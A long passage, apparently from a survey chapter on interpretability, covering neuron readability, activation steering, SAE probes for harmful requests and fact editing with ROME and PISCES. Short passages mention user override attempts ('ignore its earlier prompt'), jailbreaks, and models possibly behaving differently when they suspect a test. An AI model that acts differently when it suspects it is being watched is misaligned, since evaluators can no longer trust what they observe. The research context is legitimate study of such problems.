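Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tried to avoid this argument over counting in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They considered three ways in which neurons could be impractical for people to interpret. Neurons might rarely play an identifiable role. They might respond strongly to inputs too varied for a short description to cover. Or no description might be precise enough to predict when they fire. The team tested each possibility on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

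They first tested how many neurons matter for each token. On every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, leaving 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts active. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of these neurons are therefore dispensable on any given token, though which ones changes from token to token.

To find out what each neuron does, Tigges and colleagues then grouped its firings by the earlier parts that drove it and the later parts that used its output, because a neuron can do the same job in two passages that look unrelated. They call each group a mode. Most neurons have a single mode or one that matters far more than the rest. The exceptions include a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode, and the researchers say that some neurons are polysemantic.

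Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each in ordinary language. The 95% figure measures whether another model, given only the description, can tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text. This test is useful, but random text is easy to tell apart from those passages, so the description "place names in Europe" would do well even if the neuron responded only to Belgium.

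A judging model with 95% accuracy can also produce many false alarms if a neuron rarely fires. Suppose the neuron fires in 100 out of 100,000 passages, and the model is wrong 5% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. The model would correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag about 5,000.

The 73% figure more closely measures what the neuron does for the model. The researchers ablate a neuron and measure how much the model's loss rises. They then replace the missing activations with values that another model guessed for each token from the neuron's description, and measure how much of the rise this reverses. The score is that amount as a share of the most the test could reverse. For instance, if ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the test could reverse at most 0.008 of that, a score of 73% would mean that the guesses reversed about 0.0058.

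That test covers strong activations only. By Section 2's standard, a good description should also predict weak activations, and there is less evidence that these descriptions do. Tigges and colleagues argue, in effect, that weak activations matter little, since removing most of them barely raised the loss. They found that neurons have most of their effect in the top 3% and bottom 3% of their range. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions merely fitted a few examples.

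### Reading what a neuron adds

A description of when a neuron fires can miss what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron looks polysemantic if we consider only when it fires, because the two topics are unrelated. An automated description of its firing, of the kind that earlier studies relied on, didn't mention the name.

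To see what a neuron adds, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. It starts with a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer. The researchers calculate how the stream at the final layer would change in response, which gives a table of numbers called a Jacobian. They average these tables over many positions in many texts to get one table J for each layer. The reading of a neuron is then

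scores = U J w

where w is the list of numbers that the neuron adds and U is the model's last step, which turns a list into one score per vocabulary entry. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the neuron's output tends to promote. For a negative activation, the neuron adds −w and every score changes sign. This applies to the John neuron, which adds the name when its activation is negative.

The J-lens averages over situations in which the same change might have different effects, and some positions are so noisy that they corrupt the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduced this problem by sorting activations into clusters and giving less weight to the clusters with poor readings. Because the lens outputs tokens, it is also better suited to concepts that have a name than to, say, a neuron that counts open brackets.

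Shone and Dunlap used these readings to re-examine three objections to neurons, and tested their hypotheses by ablating neurons or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. One objection was that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases. This is compatible with neurons firing on varied inputs, because w is fixed. Whatever text activates the John neuron, it can add only some amount of w or its opposite.

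Another objection was that a concept's representation changes from layer to layer, so researchers would have to learn to interpret each layer separately. The study found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The last objection was that facts involve too many neurons to trace. The study partly supported this, because making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

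### The number of neurons in a prediction

Readable neurons would help less if every prediction needed an enormous number of them. A November 2026 replication by a group that posts as inneratom-ai suggests that this is the case. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) notes that the sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues comes from a single model. The group tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models, and the other 17 were "dense", meaning that every token goes through the whole of each MLP layer. The group allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

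Larger dense models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

| Dense family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000, 286,000 | 20.5 times |
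| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000, 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000, 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000, 170,000 | 1.4 times |

inneratom-ai also found that the 7.8% of neurons kept in the Goodfire test leaves something out. The model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues did not remove any of its activations. Once the shared expert counts too, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12%.

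Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective than they are, because the router sends each expert only certain tokens. In two such models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. So in those models, much of the apparent selectivity comes from sorting the tokens and is little evidence about the neurons themselves. The group hasn't run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

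No person can follow 286,000 neurons through one prediction. That many are needed to keep the model's general ability to predict text almost intact, but a researcher usually wants to explain one behaviour. The neurons that matter for a single answer may be far fewer, as the earlier work on sparse neuron circuits found. AI agents can also read many more labels than people can. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that larger models will become simple enough to read because each token uses a smaller fraction of their neurons.

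Several well-known researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay for broader reasons. According to *Media Monitor*, Potts told MIT Technology Review that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. But in his own notes, *Methodological disaster zone*, he gives his personal opinion that gated MLP layers already resemble SAEs, which reduces the need to train a separate one. Potts seems to doubt the essay's evidence more than the idea of reading neurons.

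Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure could be right even if 90% of poles have one main job, because it is about how much of the whole computation people can explain, while Cammarata's is about how many parts have a recognisable job. Someone can know what every part of a car is for without knowing why the engine stalls when it rains. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture.

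*Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata thinks some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Combinations could matter even without superposition. Suppose two neurons encode French as (1, 1) and computer code as (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so they don't interfere, but the first neuron responds equally to both. A researcher must read the two neurons together to tell French from code.

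### From predicting a neuron to predicting the model

A description that predicts when a neuron will fire on new text captures something regular about the neuron, and can make the neuron usable as a detector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by such descriptions and used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

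A description of when a neuron fires isn't enough to predict the model's behaviour. A neuron could fire reliably on dangerous requests while the refusal depends on something else, just as information can sit in the residual stream unused. The description also leaves out what the neuron adds when it fires, as the John example shows. Even when researchers know both when a neuron fires and what it adds, other neurons may cancel its contribution before it reaches the output. Putting guessed activations back into the model avoids some of these problems because it measures their effect on the model, but only for one neuron at a time and only on the prediction of text in general.

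A small average rise in loss can include large rises on a few tokens. If a model's loss is 2.0 per token, a 2.9% rise adds an average of 0.058. If all the damage fell on 1% of tokens, the loss on those would rise by 5.8, and the model would give the correct token about 1/330 of the probability it did before. Nothing suggests that the damage in the Goodfire test was so concentrated. But refusing a request or deciding to deceive a user may involve very few tokens, so a small average rise doesn't show that the weak activations are unimportant for these behaviors.

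The choice of text also matters for descriptions. testingthewaters (2026), replying to both Goodfire pieces in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that a main reason for interpretability research was to explain and anticipate new behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that researchers wrote and tested on ordinary text may be accurate for that text but miss behaviour that is rare in it. For example, the Colorado neuron's tornado mode is rare in ordinary text, so someone who had read only the label "Colorado" would not expect the neuron to respond to a passage about a storm in Kansas.

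## Changing a running model by turning features up or down

If a feature is a direction in activation space, the most direct way to use it for control is to push a model's activations along that direction while the model runs. In its basic form, steering is a single addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is a token's list of activations at some layer (usually in the residual stream), v is the direction, and α sets the strength. The later layers use h′ as if the earlier layers had produced it. A negative α turns the feature down, and an α of zero leaves the model unchanged.

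### Finding a direction, and what else it moves

One of the three main ways researchers get v is to subtract one average from another, as in the earlier example of polite and rude replies. This method, called difference in means, requires labelled examples.

They can also use a column v of an SAE's decoder whose label matches the behaviour. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses a common variant called clamping, which fixes the feature's strength at α instead of adding the same amount at every token. If the feature's strength at a token is z, clamping adds (α − z)v. With α = 10, it adds 10v where the feature is absent and 4v where its strength is already 6. The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce stays unchanged.

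Finally, gradient descent can find v. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts v until adding it makes the model assign high probability to example responses that show the behaviour.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with h = (2, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 3. Then

h′ = (2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4)

The reading along v is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second, and it rises from 2 to 5, as intended. But if the model represents a second feature along (1, 0), its reading also rises, from 2 to 3.8. If v represents politeness and the second feature represents agreeing with the user, a researcher who makes the model more polite this way also makes it more likely to agree with the user.

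A push of α along v changes the reading along another unit-length direction u by α(u·v), which here is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. A researcher who knew about the second feature could avoid changing it by adding 3.75 along (0, 1) instead. That gives (2, 4.75), which raises the reading along v to 5 and leaves the second feature at 2. But if a network has more features than dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, there is usually no direction perpendicular to all the other features, so a push meant for one feature changes the reading of at least one other. The harm depends on the later layers, which may respond to a large shift but not a small one.

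### From the Golden Gate Bridge to social bias

The feature behind Golden Gate Claude came from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) lists other features for San Francisco, immunology and function calls in code. In May 2024 Anthropic's researchers tested whether features were labeled correctly by clamping them to unusually high or low values, and the effects of clamping the bridge feature matched its label.

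This only loosely supports premise 2, that acting on a part changes behaviour as its description predicts. The label predicted only the topic, and the researchers judged the result by reading a few examples. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) later measured the effects of 29 features related to social bias and political views. The team varied the strength of each feature from −20 to 20 and gave the steered model multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration, a set of questions that measures nine kinds of social bias, and two tests of knowledge.

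Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's general knowledge. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model was sometimes unusable. The same range worked for all 29 features, which surprised the team.

Inside that range, features often did what their labels suggested, but they also did other things. Anthropic reported these changes as the strength went from −5 to 5:

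| Feature | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | gender bias | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | age bias | +13% |
| Anti-abortion stance | anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Anti-abortion stance | anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Immigration | anti-immigration answers | +3.9% |

The abortion feature had over five times as much effect on answers about immigration as the immigration feature did. The "gender bias awareness" feature increased both gender bias and age bias, and age bias more, although a reader might expect from the label that it would reduce them. Anthropic's explanation is that its labels described the texts on which a feature was active, and turning the feature up may not have a matching effect on the output. The John neuron had the same mismatch between when it fired and what it added.

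Turning up one feature, "multiple perspectives and balance", came close to what a developer would want. It lowered bias in all nine categories, including a 17% drop in age bias, and the model answered the questions as accurately as before. Still, the team tested only 29 of the model's millions of features, on multiple-choice questions, with only ten sampled answers per question. The team also steered the model while it processed the question, so some of the effects may come from the model misinterpreting the question.

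*Evaluating feature steering* mentions a small comparison with prompting on the abortion and immigration questions, in which prompting had side effects comparable to those of steering. This weakens the case against steering on premise 3, but it doesn't support premise 4, that acting on parts works better than methods that ignore the internals.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a similar trade-off in Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. Turning up a refusal feature made the model refuse more safe requests and lowered its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a question in those tests, so the scores fell because either the feature or the act of turning it up interfered with other abilities.

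Goodfire made feature steering available to the public in September 2024, in a chat interface and later an API for the open model Llama 3 8B. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that some features were easy to steer with, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Goodfire suspects that the model builds up some features over several layers. If so, steering at layer 19, where Goodfire had trained its sparse autoencoder, would change only part of such a feature, and later layers would add the rest as usual.

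Goodfire also found that preventing a behaviour often required changing several features, while changing one was usually enough to turn a behaviour on. The SAE contained near-duplicates of many features, so turning down one left the others active. Later layers may also restore what an intervention removes. This matters for safety because developers often want to stop a behaviour. Goodfire had retired the demo and the API by February 2026.

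### Steering against a plain instruction

The obvious alternative to turning up a baseball feature is to tell the model to write about baseball. AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu, Chris Potts and others released in 2025, compares the two on 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Each method has to make the model bring a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions, such as a request for a poem. Another language model then rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept (c), follows the instruction (i) and is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

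score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The score is zero if any rating is zero. An answer with full marks scores 2, and an answer with a 1 on one rating and full marks on the rest scores 1.5. A fluent answer that is full of baseball but doesn't address the request scores zero, so a model like Golden Gate Claude would score badly.

Prompting clearly did best, followed by fine-tuning methods such as LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones fixed. SAE features did far worse. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the prompting test on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using prompts of about 93 tokens each, and got an average score of 1.079 out of 2. This average doesn't show how the scores were distributed, since it would be about the same if 54% of answers were perfect and the rest failed completely.

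Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that bad labels were part of the problem. They matched features to the tags that people put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, instead of using labels written by a language model. They measured how active each feature was in each post, tested how well this predicted each tag, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used the same strength for all of them.

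On several forums, steering with these features now scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench. On the concept rating alone, the gap to prompting mostly closed. This is good evidence that some SAE features have the effects their labels predict, and that AxBench underestimated them.

The comparison with LoRA is biased in the features' favour, however, because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original concepts. The new labels were easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Prompting still had the best overall score. The features' remaining disadvantage was therefore mostly in fluency and following the instruction, as one would expect if steering damages the model a little. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "*controlled* damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research. Their method also gives up much of the SAE's practical advantage, because it needs labelled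 data to find the right feature, and with labelled data a researcher can compute or train a direction without an SAE.

Directions trained for steering do better. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared a "shift adapter", a trained shift of the activations, with LoRA on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Over the same 500 concepts, the shift scored 0.867 and LoRA 0.914. For both methods, the training settings for each concept came from results on the other 499, so they were not tuned to the concept being scored.

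Some evidence also suggests that sparse features can help a method that already works. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steers models towards the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks learning tasks from remembering facts to creating something new. Its sparse method had the best AxBench score on five of the six levels. The advantage over a dense counterpart was tiny for "evaluate" (1.399 against 1.389) and larger for "create" (0.764 against 0.697). Every method did badly on "remember", where the model has to stop elaborating. Goodfire had also found it harder to suppress a behaviour than to add one.

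### Learning from how prompts work

A prompt also changes a model's activations, so researchers can measure that change and try to reproduce it. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran the same response through a model twice, once with a steering prompt in front and once without. The difference between the two sets of activations at each token is the change the prompt caused.

They found that prompts push hard on some tokens and barely at all on others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector αv to every token. If a prompt pushes three successive tokens by 0, 0 and 6, a constant push with the same average moves each by 2, which needlessly disturbs the first two and is too weak on the third.

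Their replacement lets the activations set the strength:

h′ = h + α · ReLU(w·h + b) · v

Training finds w, b and v. The model gets no push at tokens where w·h + b is negative. For training data, the researchers generated responses with a steering prompt and could keep only those that showed the behaviour and made sense. Learning only from the prompt's successes might make the method better than the prompt. They trained some versions to reproduce the prompted activations and others to make the successful responses likely, and they applied the push either at one layer or at all of them.

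The new method beat earlier activation steering on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on two of them, AxBench and a test of personas. It also gives some support to the larger argument, because Heyman and Vandeputte learned what was wrong with constant steering, and how to fix it, by looking inside the model. But this knowledge was about how strongly prompts act on each token, and they didn't need to label any features or identify a circuit to get it. They obtained the direction v by training.

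The result looks less favourable once researchers measure more side effects. AxBench checks only whether the answer is fluent and on topic. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and also measured knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness, and resistance to jailbreaks. It tested methods with adjustable strength at a range of settings and recorded both the intended effect and the damage at each one.

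Any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more damage overall. On the larger model, Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer version raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of a possible 2, but lowered the other measures by an average of 0.12 after scaling. For nearly every method, increasing the strength increased both the intended effect and the damage, much as one would expect from the worked example. Methods that trained their interventions generally balanced the two better than those that computed a direction without training.

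Yang and colleagues combined the side effects into one number, so a developer who cares only about, say, mathematics might rank the methods differently. Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. Still, this is the broadest comparison, and it counts against premise 4 for tasks that both prompts and steering can do.

### Whether the effect is reliable

Steering can work on average and still fail on particular inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, made steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types worked on average, but the effect varied greatly between inputs and was often the opposite of the one intended. A developer trying to reduce harmful answers would make them more likely on some inputs.

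They also found a likely reason. The vector v is the average of the differences in activations between paired contrasting examples, and steering worked better when those differences pointed in similar directions. If two pairs give (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average is (2, 0), which points roughly the same way as both. If they give (1, 2) and (1, −2), the average is (1, 0), which points in a quite different direction from both. Researchers can therefore partly predict whether a behaviour is steerable before trying to steer it. Some behaviours apparently don't correspond to a single direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that vectors often transfer poorly to contexts unlike the ones they came from, for example when the prompt changes.

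Some evidence on transfer is positive. Yang and colleagues found a strength that worked in English and used it on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, where it often still had the intended effect. But answers became less fluent and less relevant to the request, which a check only for whether the concept still appeared would miss.

A method can also work on one model and fail on another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) took three methods that researchers had developed on a few models and tested them on up to 36 models from 14 families. None of the three uses SAE features, but each depends on a claim about how transformers work internally.

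Two of these methods use a vector in place of the examples in a prompt. If a prompt lists several countries with their capitals, a model will usually continue the pattern. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts, and researchers add it to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples. A task vector is the activations at one layer from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the activations at that layer on a prompt without them. Da Silva and colleagues tried 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses and translation, and measured how much of the accuracy with five examples each vector recovered. The table gives the share of model and task combinations that reached each level of recovery.

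| Method | At least half of the accuracy | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, standard settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

The last two rows are optimistic because they use the best settings found in a search over the layer, the strength and the number of heads. The failures also give some reason to doubt the explanation behind function vectors, that a handful of heads handles many such tasks. In one Mistral model, the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512.

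The third method, DoLa, changes the output probabilities instead of the activations. It assumes that facts emerge gradually from layer to layer, so it favours tokens whose probability grew between an earlier layer and the last. On a truthfulness test, DoLa raised the accuracy of the first Llama 7B model from 0.26 to 0.32, but it did not change the accuracy of Llama 3 8B and lowered that of Qwen 2 7B from 0.39 to 0.37. Da Silva and colleagues looked at the layers of several models and found that right and wrong answers became likely at the same layer, so DoLa had little basis for telling them apart. In Woodward's terms, the explanation behind DoLa lacked stability, since it described one family of models much better than the others.

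### Features as detectors

A developer could also monitor a feature without changing the activations, for example to decide when to block an answer or start steering. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well SAE features detect requests with harmful intent. They expected features to do well on unfamiliar requests, because a probe built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

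They trained probes on 4,046 requests to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, some of them harmless and some disguised with jailbreaks. They then tested the probes on 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. An ordinary linear probe on the activations scored 0.999, where the score is the chance that the probe rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one. No probe on a single SAE feature could fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap between them and the linear probe.

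Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations, its score fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of request but by 0.048 on new ones. Smith and colleagues also considered that the model may not represent "harmful intent" as one concept, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no feature for it.

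The features helped the team find a mistake in the dataset. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests detected question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this clue and others like it, which also helped the linear probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results on such debugging tasks without SAEs.

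Because of these and other negative results, the DeepMind team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. The experiment tested detection, so it doesn't show that steering with features fails. Internal methods in general still look promising, since the winning probe reads the model's activations and would take little compute to run. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that labelled features are the best way to use those activations.

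### What a fair comparison would need

These tests favour prompting in some ways. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that developers train chat models to follow instructions, so prompting is well suited to a goal that fits in one sentence. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that AxBench's concepts are often very specific and aren't organised by subject or level of detail. Making a model mention baseball may be weak evidence that a method can make it more cautious in general. The ratings are also imperfect, as Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that matched the concept but received a concept score of zero.

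In other ways the tests favour steering. A steering prompt needs only the name of the concept, while Yang and colleagues gave each trained method 72 pairs of example responses. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths for every feature but only one prompt for each concept. A developer with the same data and time could write several prompts and keep the best. The comparison should also include the resources used to train the SAE, unless they are spread over many uses.

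Even if prompting beats steering in a fair comparison on ordinary requests, steering could still be worth some damage when a prompt gives too little control over degree. An instruction to be "slightly more formal" may do almost nothing or too much, while α can be adjusted continuously. Steering could also be worth it when users try to override the developer's instructions. A user can write text that tells the model to ignore its earlier prompt, but a vector that the developer adds at every token isn't part of the text and doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Users might still find inputs that counteract the vector, so this advantage needs testing against people who are trying to defeat it.

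Steering could also help when a prompt would spoil the result. For example, a developer may want to know how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, but a prompt that says "this is not a test" might make it suspicious. Turning down a feature for "this is a test" avoids adding that clue. A benchmark that rewards mentioning baseball can't measure this benefit. However, this use requires suppressing a feature, which Goodfire found harder than adding one, and the developer has no simple way to check whether it worked. If the model then behaves well, it may do so even when it doesn't suspect a test, or another feature may still represent that it is being tested.

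## Why finding where something is represented may not show how to change it

A developer may be able to read "this is a test" from a model's activations and still not know what to change so that the model behaves as if there were no test. Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with making systems such as aircraft behave as intended, treats reading and changing as separate abilities. A system is observable if engineers can work out its internal state from their measurements. It is controllable if their inputs can move it from any state to any other. For example:

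x₁(t + 1) = 0.5·x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t + 1) = 0.9·x₂(t)

Suppose engineers choose the input u and measure both x₁ and x₂ at every step, which makes the system observable. They can set x₁ to any value in one step. If x₁ is 4 and they want 7, they choose u = 5, because 0.5 × 4 + 5 = 7. But neither u nor x₁ appears in the equation for x₂, so if x₂ starts at 10, it goes to 9, 8.1 and 7.29 whatever the engineers do, and better sensors wouldn't help.

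*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers know every connection in a neural network, can read all its variables at once, and can set any of them. On a single prompt, a researcher can easily get almost any token by overwriting the final activations. Developers want a change that produces the right behaviour on a vast number of prompts, most of which nobody has tried. This is harder because they don't know which of the possible changes will do it.

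An obvious guess is that researchers can change something a model has learned by editing the place where the model represents it. They first tested this guess thoroughly on simple facts.

### How to locate a fact and rewrite it

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which runs a model three times. In the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and gives "Seattle" a high probability. In the second, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually stops the model from predicting the right answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore the normal activations at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those activations carry information about where the Space Needle is.

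Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed its whole name.

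To test this, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats W₂, the MLP layer's second table of weights, as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key k is the list of neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over short random contexts. Gradient descent then finds a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it. Finally, ROME changes the weights:

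W₂′ = W₂ + (v − W₂k)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The table C records which neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text. Multiplying W₂′ by k, the key for the Space Needle, gives exactly v. For any other key q, the edit changes the output in the same direction, scaled by kᵀC⁻¹q / kᵀC⁻¹k. This ratio is 1 for the Space Needle and should be close to zero for most unrelated subjects.

After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL almost always rated the new, false answer as more likely than the true one, and it did so on 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, it rated the true answer as more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. On average, edits carried over to paraphrases best when made around layer 18, among the middle layers that causal tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood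 where and how the model stores facts.

### Whether the location predicted the best edit

Earlier work had shown only that tracing pointed to the middle layers on average and that edits worked best there on average. The two might still not match for a particular fact, so Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, already got right, then used ROME to rewrite each fact at nine different layers, one at a time.

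The tracing score was the share of the lost probability that a layer restored. In one example, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise, so a layer that raised it to 0.462 would score 0.5. The editing score was the increase in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase.

If location matters, facts with a high tracing score at layer 6 should be easier to rewrite at layer 6. The correlation was −0.13, slightly the wrong way round, and at most layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in edit success they could predict from each kind of information:

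| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing score | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Someone choosing where to edit would do better to ignore the tracing and always pick an early-to-middle layer.

There was little for tracing to predict in this test because ROME worked at almost every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so much of the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer alone. But the team also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across these combinations, layer choice explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

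Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. Tracing was still useful for choosing the token, since ROME works better at the last token of the subject's name than at other tokens.

### Later tests

Despite this result, researchers still look for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour and then change them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises more than 200 papers around this approach.

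Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the link between localization and editing on truthfulness instead of single facts. Following an earlier method, they trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model and picked the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a steering vector at those heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like strong evidence that the chosen heads have a special role in truthfulness.

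They then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. The trained edit worked about as well at the chosen heads as one that could use every head, but it often worked just as well at random heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were each enough on their own, though none of the five had high probe accuracy. So the location mattered when the edit was a simple vector computed from the same activations as the probe, but hardly mattered once training had found a better edit.

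Results are more encouraging for a method that uses knowledge of what a model's weights *write*. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) tests PISCES, a method for removing whole topics, such as Harry Potter, from a model. PISCES runs a sparse autoencoder on w, the list of numbers that each neuron adds to the residual stream, and looks for features that promote words about the topic. A person checks the selected features. PISCES then finds the neurons whose w strongly contains one of these features, sets the feature to a negative value, and writes the edited w back into the model.

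The researchers removed 11 topics from two models, then asked the models questions about each topic and similar ones, such as *The Lord of the Rings*. They also trained the edited models further on text about the removed topic that didn't contain the answers, to see whether the knowledge came back. The table compares PISCES with some competing methods, with accuracy as a percentage of the original model's.

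| Model | Method | Removed topic | Similar topics | Removed topic after more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 51.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | ELM (fine-tuning) | 15.0% | 53.9% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | MEMIT (a successor to ROME) | 16.1% | 38.0% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU (fine-tuning) | 8.3% | 86.7% | 93.2% |

PISCES was only slightly better at removing a topic, but it generally did less damage to similar topics, and less of the knowledge came back. Much of it still did, so the edit had hidden some of the knowledge rather than removing it.

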